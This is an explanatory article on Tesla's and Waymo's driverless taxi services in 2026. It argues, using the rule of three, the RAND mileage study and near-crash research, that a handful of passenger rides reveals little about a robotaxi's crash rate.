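# What rides in Tesla Cybercabs and Waymos can show about driverless safety

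## Tesla's and Waymo's driverless taxis in autumn 2026

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Two companies dominated the American debate about robotaxis in autumn 2026. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, ran the larger service. *'A Storm of Cybercabs'* (Condon, 2026) cites a monitoring site's count of more than 4,000 Waymo cars in 14 cities. Tesla, Elon Musk's electric car company, ran more than 200 driverless cars in six cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla also calls its ride service "Robotaxi", with a capital R, but some of its rides have a human at the wheel.

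In October 2026, a writer at the newsletter Understanding Robots took repeated rides with Tesla and Waymo in San Francisco and Austin, and argued that such rides provide little evidence of how safe a driverless car is. To follow that argument, readers need to know what kind of ride each one was, because Tesla's rides in the two cities shared a brand but differed both legally and in practice.

### Who is driving

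Engineers classify driving software on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the professional body SAE International. At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person is still the driver and has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla sells a Level 2 system to car owners as FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) for investors states in a footnote that the software requires supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

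At Level 4 the software does all the driving within set limits and has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself when it cannot continue, so nobody aboard needs to be able to drive. The limits make up the service area, meaning the streets, hours and conditions in which a company accepts trips. A service area can be very wide. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an R Street Institute op-ed friendly to the industry, reports that in August 2026 California's regulator let Waymo expand to 18 counties, on every kind of road, by day and night and in rain, fog and hail, with widespread snow or ice as the only real exception.

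Moving from Level 2 to Level 4 takes more than fixing the last few mistakes, because the software loses the driver who was catching them. Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100. The car then crashes once in 100,000 miles and feels superb to ride in. Without the driver, the same software crashes once in 1,000 miles. The supervised record reflects both the software and the human, and nobody can work out the software's share without knowing how often the human stepped in. Waymo, which competes with Tesla, gave a similar warning in August 2026, when it called the plan of growing a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit". It did not name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took the remark to be aimed at the company.

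Cars with a safety monitor fall between the two levels. The monitor is a company employee who rides in the car, watches the software and can stop the vehicle. Tesla began in Austin with monitors in the front passenger seat. Electrek's *Tesla's Robotaxis are officially powered by human drivers* (2025) described this as Tesla's consumer product with the supervisor moved one seat over, and said Tesla chose that seat because Texas law permitted it and it looked better than having a person behind the wheel. Electrek is a trade site that has become very critical of Tesla, but its description is fair, because a person employed to stop the car is still supervising it.

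A driverless ride has nobody in the car who is employed to drive or stop it. This definition includes some of Tesla's early rides in Austin that few people would call unsupervised. They had no monitor in the car, but staff watched from outside, at times from a second car following behind.

Driverless cars still rely on remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a car or, in some services, steer it. Waymo's remote staff answer the car's questions, such as whether it is safe to proceed through a construction zone, but do not control it. This account comes from an Electrek report quoted at length in *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR, 2026), a post on a blog openly hostile to Tesla. Tesla told California's regulator in February 2026 that it employed remote operators in both Austin and the Bay Area, all of them in the United States, with American driving licences, background checks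 and drug testing. It described them as a second layer behind the human driver in the car, and argued that the two layers together were more reliable than Waymo's arrangement. As evidence, it cited the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo cars blocked streets. Tesla had a point about that night, but its argument relied partly on having a human driver in the car, which a robotaxi is meant to do without.

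### Two ways of perceiving the road

A Waymo carries cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light from a spinning unit on the roof and timing their return. Radar does the same with radio waves, but in less detail. The car's computer combines the sensor data into a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, and Waymo also supplies it with a detailed map of the streets. A Tesla has eight cameras, no lidar and no radar. A neural network, which is software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, uses the video to identify objects, estimate their dimensions and plan a path.

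Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces Waymo's design back to an attempt that used cameras alone. In the mid-1990s the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns sent Mercedes sedans down the autobahn at up to 130 kilometres an hour, and on one journey of 1,600 kilometres the software did 95% of the driving. But cameras do not measure distance directly, so the software had to infer it by comparing successive frames. When another car cut in sharply, the software needed several frames to locate it, which was dangerous at autobahn speed.

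Ten years later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless run across the desert. The best entrant in 2004 managed 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. Five vehicles finished in 2005. The advantage of the winner, Stanford's "Stanley", was software that could combine readings from cameras, lidar and radar, which the 2004 front-runner had already carried. When dust from a vehicle ahead blinded the camera and the lidar, the radar could still detect metal obstacles. The main argument for Waymo's design is still that different sensors fail in different conditions, so bad conditions seldom disable all of them at once. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, ran Google's project from 2009.

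Tesla rejected all this, most forcefully at an investor event in April 2019, where Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued that people drive with their eyes and brain, and that road signs, traffic lights and lane markings are made to be seen. In his view, camera images therefore already contain the information a driver needs, and the hard part is understanding them, which lidar does little to help with. He thought lidar gave engineers a false sense of progress. Musk also objected to detailed maps, arguing that a car that depends on one will fail when the street changes.

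Tesla's case also rests on cost and data. According to Miller's figures, a Waymo in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, compared with perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. Tesla could put its cheaper hardware in every car it sold and collect data from all of them. By 2019, it had over a billion miles of data from cars with its driver-assistance system, while Waymo had about 10 million. Having more cars speeds up the process Karpathy described, in which engineers find a situation that the software handles badly, pull similar examples from customers' cars, retrain the network on them and send the new version back to the cars.

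Miller doubts that a camera is as good as an eye. A camera needs light from elsewhere, whereas lidar and radar emit their own signals. Low sun can blind a camera. At night, headlights pick out road signs and tail lights well enough, but a pedestrian in dark clothes is much harder to detect, and cameras lack the human eye's cells for dim light. Miller also points to crashes in Florida in 2016 and 2019, when Teslas on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, drove into the sides of white lorries. In October 2024 the federal road safety agency opened an investigation after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Condon reported that in September 2026 regulators were still examining the software's role in low-visibility crashes.

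These cases show that the weakness is real, but they are poor evidence about the taxis of late 2026, because they involved earlier software and human drivers who were supposed to be watching and also failed to react. A weakness in perception also doesn't have to cause a crash. When glare or darkness degrades its camera images, a car can slow down, which only delays the passenger. Waymo's sensors are a good reason to expect fewer failures in the dark and in low sun, but only data from real driving can show how many crashes that prevents, if any.

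### From Phoenix to the Cybercab

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It dropped its waiting list in San Francisco in June 2024 and began carrying passengers in Austin through the Uber app in March 2025.

Three months later, in June 2025, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in ordinary Model Y cars with a monitor in the passenger seat. At the end of July it started a second service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with drivers. Musk said Robotaxis would reach half of the American population by the end of the year, but they did not. In October he promised that the Austin monitors would also be gone by the end of the year.

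He missed that one by less, since the first Austin rides without a monitor came in January 2026, but they were scarce for some months. In April, Electrek's *Tesla seems to say robotaxi launch will be pushed back* (2026) reported "vanishingly few" of them, often with supervision from outside the car. Tesla (2026) told investors that it launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston that same month and added Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. No established technology outlet concluded that the Austin fleet as a whole had probably lost its monitors until late August, when Bonk (2026) published an article with the hedged headline *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

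The Cybercab followed on 3 and 4 September, when Tesla put dozens of them on the streets of Austin. Production had begun in the spring, and employees had been riding in the cars around the Texas factory since July. The Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard can take control, whereas a Model Y passenger could conceivably climb into the front seat.

### What a Tesla passenger got in October 2026

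| Where | Who was in charge of the car | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | The software, in a Model Y or a Cybercab | Miles without a monitor that Tesla reported for mid-October |
| Dallas, Houston | The software, since April | Status in July: "Ramping Unsupervised" |
| Miami, Orlando, Tampa | The software, since July | Status in July: "Ramping Unsupervised" |
| San Francisco Bay Area | A human driver using FSD (Supervised) | Status in July: "Safety Driver" |
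| Phoenix, Las Vegas | No public service as of July | Status in July: "Preparations Underway" |

The Austin row has the strongest support. Tesla reported 438,000 miles there with no safety monitor aboard for the week ending 18 October. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, accepted that figure as real but disputed Musk's interpretation of it. The rows for the other Texas and Florida cities rely on Tesla's own label, and a city described as "ramping" could still have an occasional car with a monitor aboard.

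California law requires a company to get a series of permits before it can carry passengers in an autonomous vehicle in San Francisco. These come from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxis. When its Bay Area service began, Tesla had one DMV permit, to test self-driving cars with a safety driver (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its only CPUC permit was a charter permit, the kind a limousine firm gets. A CPUC spokesperson said in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* that Tesla therefore could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, paid or unpaid, "with or without a driver".

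Tesla got around this by labelling its system Level 2. California does not class a car running FSD (Supervised) as autonomous, because the human driver is expected to be in control the whole time. The Star's *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area* (2025) explained this reasoning before the launch, when the CPUC declined to say whether Tesla could use the software on charter trips. Tesla confirmed in its February 2026 filing that it was using the software on those trips. The software may therefore have done most of the steering on a given ride in San Francisco, even though the person in the front seat was legally the driver throughout.

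Anyone who took a Tesla in San Francisco in October 2026 very likely, though not certainly, had a driver. In July, Tesla listed the Bay Area under "Safety Driver" and cited the charter permit by number. When Electrek asked the CPUC again during 2026, the agency said nothing had changed. Switching to driverless rides between July and October would have required permits that take time to come into force in California.

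The legal category also determines what outsiders can learn. Waymo files detailed trip data with the CPUC, but Tesla, as a charter operator, does not. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla told the commission that extending quarterly reports to Level 2 services would be "burdensome". In the same proceeding, it opposed Waymo's proposal to bar such services from calling themselves "driverless" or "robotaxi".

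### The crash reporting order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal road safety agency, has had a standing order requiring companies to report a crash if automated driving or Level 2 assistance was running at the time or in the 30 seconds before, whoever was at fault. Reports of serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or put someone in hospital, are due within days. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the car was driving itself, but mostly don't have to be reported if a human was driving with Level 2 assistance. Because of this difference, a scraped bumper can be reportable on a Tesla ride in Austin but not on one in San Francisco. The agency publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep the description of events confidential. As of February 2026 Tesla had done so for every robotaxi crash, while Waymo and the other operators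 let the public read theirs, according to the Electrek report that DSHR quotes. One of the federal investigations that Condon lists concerns Tesla's failure to report crashes promptly. The agency does not collect mileage under the order, so anyone who wants a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the company, and then compare the rate with a human benchmark, meaning the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

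## The October 2026 rides and the writer's argument

The writer at Understanding Robots was a sceptic of Tesla, and weighed the company's expansion on the basis that casual rides provide little evidence about safety. Other details of the article were not available, including the writer's name, the number of rides, what happened on them, the verdict on Tesla and any published replies. The claim about casual rides can still be assessed because it does not depend on how those trips went. The general case for it follows, though the writer may have put it differently.

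An observation supports a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. A smooth ride is likely in both a safe car and a fairly dangerous one, since even bad drivers complete most trips without hitting anything. A car that crashed once in 10,000 miles would very probably complete a few dozen short trips without crashing, and so would a car a hundred times safer.

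How much a good ride should change a sceptic's mind therefore depends on what the sceptic believed. One driverless trip would disprove the belief that a car with only cameras could not cross Austin with nobody in charge of it. But a sceptic who thought such a car would crash too often could reasonably think much the same after a dozen pleasant trips. People arguing about Tesla often switch from one of these beliefs to the other.

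Bad rides are harder to dismiss. A safe car should almost never run a red light, so one well-documented case can count for more than many uneventful trips. Long waits, odd routes and awkward drop-offs matter to customers, but they are weak evidence about crashes, and a car that hesitates may just be more cautious. A sceptic also has to avoid treating the same pause as caution in a Waymo and confusion in a Tesla.

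Verdicts based on a few rides can differ. Lowe came away impressed in *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered* (November 2026). Three days later, Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* relayed the British broadcaster's complaint that one of the two cars he booked never moved and the other ran red lights. Both could be accurate accounts of the same fleet.

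### Why the comparison is uneven

In San Francisco, anyone who compared the two services was very likely comparing Waymo's software with Tesla's software plus a human driver. A driver can correct a mistake with a small movement that a passenger in the back doesn't notice, so a smooth Tesla ride there could not even show that the car could drive without help. News coverage can also obscure the driver's role. Sherwood News called the staff in Tesla's Bay Area cars "safety monitors", although they were legally the drivers.

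Austin offered a closer match, since both companies were running driverless cars there by October, but the cars may not have been driving the same roads. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reported a rider's complaint from mid-September that the trip took so long because the Cybercab could not use highways. That is one customer's account, and Tesla may have lifted the restriction by October. If it had not, a Cybercab and a Waymo booked for the same journey could have taken quite different routes. It is unclear which car this would make look safer, because staying off highways avoids high-speed crashes but also means more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians per mile.

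Comparing Tesla's rides in San Francisco with its rides in Austin would not solve the problem, because the streets, the supervision and sometimes the car model were different. If the Austin rides felt rougher, the cause might be the roads or the lack of a driver. Passengers also choose when and where to travel. Someone who rides mostly on dry afternoons learns little about how the cars handle darkness or low sun, the conditions in which Tesla's reliance on cameras raises the most doubt.

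Tesla's expansion is a different kind of evidence from a passenger's rides, because the company has data from every trip and a passenger knows only a few. Its decision to remove the monitors suggests that it was satisfied with that data. But the decision doesn't show how safe Tesla required the cars to be, and Musk's public deadlines gave the company a reason to hurry.

The fleet has covered far more ground than any reviewer could. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's reported total at one million unsupervised miles when the Cybercab launched, and Waymo's lead at 200 million miles. Lambert reported that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, while Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. Those totals are large enough that comparing them with crash counts would give information about safety that a passenger's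 impressions cannot.

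## How many rides or miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Suppose that a car crashes r times per mile on average, where r is very small, and that every mile carries the same risk. The chance of getting through one mile without a crash is 1 − r. The chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn). So a car that crashes once in 10,000 miles on average still has a 37% chance, e^(−1), of covering 10,000 miles without a crash.

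The same formula gives an upper limit on the crash rate r after n miles without a crash. Statisticians usually set this limit at the rate that would give a car a 5% chance of such a record. Setting exp(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so r is about 3/n. According to this "rule of three", the failure rate after n trials without a failure is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. "95% confidence" means that a car with a higher crash rate would go n miles without a crash less than 5% of the time. The probability that the car's crash rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the car beforehand.

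Twenty rides of five miles each without a failure add up to 100 miles, which rules out only failure rates worse than about one in 33 miles. A car that bad would crash on roughly one ride in seven, which is obviously unsafe. Another twenty rides without a failure would only move the limit to one in 67 miles. Anyone comparing two companies, as the Understanding Robots writer did in October, also has to count each company's miles separately and leave out any Tesla ride with a driver.

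### Telling a good car from a bad one

The rule of three sets a limit for one car, but a passenger comparing services wants to know how well a few rides can distinguish a safe car from a dangerous one. If a dangerous car crashes every 10,000 miles on average and a safe car every million, the chance of completing 100 miles without a crash is 0.990 for the dangerous car and 0.9999 for the safe one, which is only 1% higher. A passenger who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the car was the safe one should raise that to only 50.2% after 100 miles without a crash.

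A crash in those 100 miles is far more informative, because it is about 100 times more likely with the dangerous car (a probability of about 0.0099) than with the safe one (0.0001). After a crash, the same passenger should be 99% sure of having ridden in the dangerous car. Casual rides can therefore reveal a dangerous car, but 99 out of 100 people who ride 100 miles in one will see no crash. They can't show that a car is safe, because a crash-free record would have to be about 30,000 miles long, or 6,000 rides, to be 20 times more likely with the safe car than with the dangerous one.

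The hundredfold ratio applies only if someone decided in advance which 100 miles to count, so it can't be used for a video that circulates because it shows a crash from somewhere in a fleet's million miles of driving. Even the safe car has a 63% chance of at least one crash over that distance. The cause of the crash matters too, because a car that another driver hits from behind at a red light may have done nothing wrong.

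### The RAND study

The best-known version of the mileage argument comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report that Kalra and Paddock wrote for RAND, an American research institute. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. At the time, Google's project had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes. As a benchmark, Kalra and Paddock used the rates for all American drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

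| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row applies the rule of three to the human rates. It gives a minimum because it assumes no failures during the test, and a real fleet will have some. Once failures occur, the precision of the estimate depends on their number. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, and at human rates 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The bottom row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it is real. Small improvements are much harder to detect than large ones. Showing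 that a car causes 5% fewer deaths takes 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into years by imagining 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The 275 million miles would take that fleet 12.5 years, and the 11 billion about 500. They concluded that companies could not do enough test driving before release to prove that their cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. A single passenger would need 320,000 five-mile rides to cover even 1.6 million miles, the smallest number in the table, which would take 88 years at ten rides a day.

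The study's mathematics still holds, but fleets are now larger than the 100 cars in its example. Waymo's total, more than 200 million miles by August 2026, exceeds every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but none of the figures for deaths. Waymo drove many of those miles with the public already in the cars, so the total doesn't contradict the study's conclusion that test miles could not prove safety before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explained that releasing the cars without that proof might improve them faster and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

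### How the human rates have changed

The study's human rates are more than a decade old, but recent official figures are close to them. The table below takes its injury and crash figures from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) and its death rate from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), both by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

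| Per 100 million miles | Rate in the RAND study | Recent rate | Clean miles needed at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 1.10 (2025) | 272 million |
| People injured | 77 | 74 (2024) | 4.0 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 190 | 188 (2024) | 1.6 million |

The death rate rose in between, to 1.38 in 2021, and then fell. A company that chose 2021 as its benchmark would have needed only 217 million miles without a death. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. That overstates the change a little, because the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. The rate varies more by state than by year. In the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimated 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Minnesota, 1.13 in California,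 1.19 in Texas and 1.60 in Mississippi.

The national crash total understates how often an average car crashes, because a collision between two cars counts as one crash but goes on both cars' records. Government estimates reproduced by the National Safety Council (NSC) put 10.9 million drivers in the 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024. That is about 332 drivers per 100 million miles, so an average car is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, rather than the 530,000 suggested by the crash total alone. By this measure, a robotaxi needs only about 0.9 million miles without such a crash to show that it matches human drivers.

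Police also never hear about many minor crashes. The RAND study's estimate, adjusted to include them, was 382 crashes per 100 million miles. NSC estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, or about 398 per 100 million miles, so RAND's adjustment still looks about right. A robotaxi company has to report scrapes that a private driver would settle without the police, so comparing its full count with police figures makes human drivers look safer than they are.

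### Using more than crash-free miles

The RAND calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout the test. Robotaxi companies keep changing their software and adding new streets, so earlier miles are only partial evidence about the current car. A new version may well be better than the last, but crash-free miles from before the update can't prove that.

The arithmetic also leaves out what people know from other sources. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defended RAND's conclusion on the condition that crash-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Engineers usually have more evidence than that, including tests on closed courses, simulations and knowledge of how the system works. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao,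 Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, which Strigini helped develop, for adding such knowledge to the road record. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a degree of belief in the car's safety and revises it as the miles accumulate. It is also conservative, in that it takes the unfavourable reading wherever the earlier evidence leaves room for doubt.

Strong evidence from before the road test can reduce the number of miles needed, but a cautious statistical method can increase it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example with 43 recorded deaths, in which the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods, and every method required a prohibitive number. Testing is harder still for outsiders because most of the earlier evidence belongs to the companies.

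### Whether small errors predict crashes

Cars brake hard, run red lights and need remote help far more often than they crash, and a passenger can count these events too. If they predict crashes, an observant passenger can learn much more than the calculations above suggest. This possibility is the strongest reason not to dismiss casual rides.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 red lights a car runs leads to a crash. After 100 miles without seeing the car run a red light, a passenger can say with 95% confidence that it runs one less than once in 33 miles, and so crashes this way less than once in 33,000 miles. That limit is a thousand times lower than the one from counting crashes over the same distance. After 200 rides, or 1,000 miles, without a red light run, the limit would be one crash in 333,000 miles, close to the average human driver's crash rate. But it covers only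 crashes that begin with running a red light, and it depends entirely on the ratio, which somebody has to measure.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of hard braking, supports part of this reasoning. It compared hard-braking events from cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. After allowing for road type, ramps, lanes and bends, it found that road segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, a pattern far too consistent to be chance. At one freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, where police had recorded more than 80 crashes in a decade, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway.

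However, the study compares stretches of road, and a passenger wants to compare drivers. A bad junction makes everyone brake, but a car that brakes more than others on the same street won't necessarily crash more. It may be braking early for a cyclist whom a worse driver would have missed. The ratio of hard braking to crashes also depends on the type of road. Going by the study's averages, California had roughly 4,000 hard-braking events per crash on local roads and roughly 600 on controlled-access highways, so using the ratio from one to estimate crashes on the other would give badly wrong answers.

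In the 100-Car study, researchers fitted ordinary people's cars with cameras and sensors and recorded their daily driving. Guo, Klauer and colleagues used the recordings in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (2010) to test whether near-crashes had the same contributing factors as crashes. The factors generally matched closely, but adding near-crashes to the data consistently made risks look smaller than they were. The team recommended using near-crashes when a study has too few crashes to analyse. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, later work at Virginia Tech, also found near-crashes useful for events of high and moderate severity.

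*Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, another analysis of the same cars, was less encouraging. It reports a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which a car almost ran into the one in front. Researchers have to decide which events count as near-crashes, and their choice can bias the result. A passenger deciding whether a sudden stop was "close" has the same problem and has no recordings to check.

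Early tests of self-driving cars in California also show that a count of small failures can miss most crashes. In those tests, a disengagement meant that the human driver took over or the software handed over control. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites one analysis in which 1 in 178 disengagements led to a crash, and another in which only 23% of crashes involved a disengagement. The data come from 2014 to 2017 and describe much older software.

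Researchers with sensor data don't have to choose a fixed ratio. For each encounter, they record how many seconds remained before the vehicles would have collided if both had kept the same speed and direction. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare events, fits a curve to the few encounters with very little time left and extends it to zero seconds, which is a crash. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues have used this approach with data from autonomous vehicles' own sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes proposals to use it to check how often automated cars collide.

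Extrapolating from near misses to crashes works only if the crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. A car that misjudges gaps will have many close calls, but one that fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark may drive smoothly until it hits one. This second kind of failure is a particular concern with a new technology, and neither riding in the car nor fitting a curve to its close calls would give much warning of it.

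Running a red light remains the best warning sign among the errors a passenger might notice. Hard braking is more ambiguous. Remote interventions are even less reliable, since a passenger may not know that one has happened, and a company can raise the number by telling its cars to ask for help sooner. None of these studies gives a ratio for converting a passenger's count of any of the three into a robotaxi's crash rate. The companies are in a better position to work one out. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI system that searches the fleet's driving, on the road and in simulation, for bad behaviour ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Small errors do carry information, as the objection says, but they are mostly useful to people who can see every trip.

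### The "false summit"

Waymo's "false summit" remark about driver assistance comes from the same post, by Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its AI foundations work. He argued that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because people and simulations can hide its weaknesses.

This is correct as a point about evidence, and the rule of three shows how much it matters. Suppose that car owners supervising the software drive a million miles without a crash. We can then be 95% confident that the owner and the software together crash less than once in about 333,000 miles. If owners catch 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, the same record shows only that the software alone would crash less than once in about 3,300 miles. If they catch 999 of every 1,000, that figure falls to about 330 miles, so a crash-free record is weaker evidence about the software when the supervision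 is better.

Supervised driving can still be useful, because when an owner takes over, the company can study what happened and estimate what the car would have done by itself. Kalra and Paddock described developers doing this with test drivers in 2016, when Google's cars almost always had a trained operator at the wheel. But such estimates are another way of predicting crashes from smaller events, with the same uncertainties. An owner may take over because the car was about to hit something, or because it was in the wrong lane for their destination.

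Waymo went further and said that only a purpose-built system could reach full autonomy safely. That doesn't follow from the weakness of supervised evidence, because a company could start with driver assistance, remove the human later and then collect the driverless miles that Waymo considers irreplaceable. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the question. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) pointed out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest record.

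Tesla's supporters, as Lambert summarised their view, expect its software to generalise, meaning that it will learn to handle streets it has never seen, and then to overtake Waymo quickly. If the software drove equally well everywhere, clean miles in Dallas would count as evidence about Miami, and Tesla would need fewer miles in each new city. But showing that its crash rates were similar from city to city would take miles in each of them. Lambert doubted the supporters' view, and in August he saw no clear evidence that Tesla was close to generalisation.

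Tesla's driverless service has grown quickly since then, from only 380,000 reported unsupervised miles in roughly its first year to more than that in a single week in Austin by October. Tesla has already turned a driver-assistance product into a driverless taxi service, so Waymo was wrong if it meant that nobody could. If Waymo meant that such a service would be less safe, we can test that by looking at how often Tesla's cars crash with no one there to correct their mistakes.

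## What other riders concluded, and what happened next

Two published verdicts on driverless taxis are now old enough to check against events. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in San Francisco in 2022. The journalist Timothy B. Lee studied videos of Tesla's Austin launch in 2025. Both judged well how slowly the companies would grow, but nothing they saw could have shown how often the cars would crash.

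### Cruise in San Francisco

Brooks had been designing mobile robots for forty years and had long doubted the industry's timetables. In *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* (2022), he described three rides that he and a colleague, Mohamed Amer, took on the night of 26 May 2022. They chose the destinations, and nobody sat in the front. Together, the trips covered 11 miles and took about an hour.

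Cruise had made those miles easy by carrying passengers only between 10.30 pm and 5 am, avoiding the busiest districts and closing on some nights because of the weather. The cars also kept to quiet streets, so the first trip was 4.8 miles, though the direct route was about 2.5. On the one stretch with real traffic, the car braked hard when vehicles passed it on the right, even with plenty of clear road ahead. A driver behind once had to brake hard to avoid hitting it. At the last pickup, the car stopped beside a construction site and did not respond when the two men waved, so they had to walk along a traffic lane to reach it. Three days earlier, a car carrying Amer had got stuck at an intersection until people came to rescue it.

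Brooks concluded that Cruise had a "minimal viable product", which was good enough to try out on customers but did not show that mass adoption was close. He thought it would be safe and easy to use in a self-contained place such as a large retirement community. In San Francisco he planned to stay with Uber, because a Cruise ride could take twice as long and the free fare did not make up for that.

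Brooks kept riding all the same, and in 2023 he was using Cruise more than once a week. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (Brooks, 2023), he put his total at almost 40 rides, with about half of the later ones in the regular taxi service. During one ride, on 19 October 2023, he felt real fear that he was about to be in a very bad accident. He rushed out his account in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part II* (Brooks, 2023) a few days later, because Cruise had just lost its permission to run driverless taxis in the city.

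The crash behind that decision happened on 2 October, when a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Sherwood News' *Confessions of a (former) robotaxi hater* attributes the suspension to the crash and to the way Cruise disclosed it. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024 and turned to automated driving for private cars.

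Brooks was right that mass adoption was some way off, and nobody ever tested his guess about retirement communities. But he could not have foreseen from his 11 miles the failure that ended Cruise. Passengers don't normally see what a car does when a person is trapped under it, and they never see how a company deals with its regulators. The bad pickup resembled that failure, in that the car didn't respond to people close by, but it was not a reliable warning, because Waymo's cars have had bad pickups too and Waymo is still in business.

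Some sceptics were right about Cruise but wrong to treat its fall as a forecast for robotaxis in general. That forecast failed within a year or two, because Waymo kept expanding in the same city. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) suggested that the sceptics may have felt vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets for causing traffic jams, getting in the way of emergency crews and occasionally injuring bystanders.

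### Sixteen hours of video from Austin

When Tesla launched its Austin service on 22 June 2025, the riders it invited were mostly influencers who already liked the company. Lee had shared an unflattering clip from the launch, but he knew that short clips can mislead. He spent the next two weeks watching 78 of the influencers' videos, which covered nearly 100 rides and more than 16 hours of driving. Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* gives his results.

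Lee counted eight mistakes and considered them all fairly minor:

- One car dithered between turning left and going straight, then drove the wrong way along an empty turning lane.
- Three cars slowed or braked for no good reason, one of them while facing the sun.
- Two tried to let passengers out in bad places, one in the middle of an intersection and the other in a left-turn lane.
- One came up behind a delivery van that was starting to reverse, and the safety monitor stopped it.
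- One touched another vehicle with its tyre while squeezing past in a car park, and the monitor eventually moved over and drove it away.

Lee found the driving better than he had expected. He still declined to call it safe, because the whole fleet of about a dozen cars had probably covered fewer than 10,000 miles. He also pointed to earlier Waymo research on software that learns only by imitating human drivers. Such software can drive well in common situations and still make mistakes in rare, dangerous ones, so a smooth ride was poor evidence of how the car would handle an emergency.

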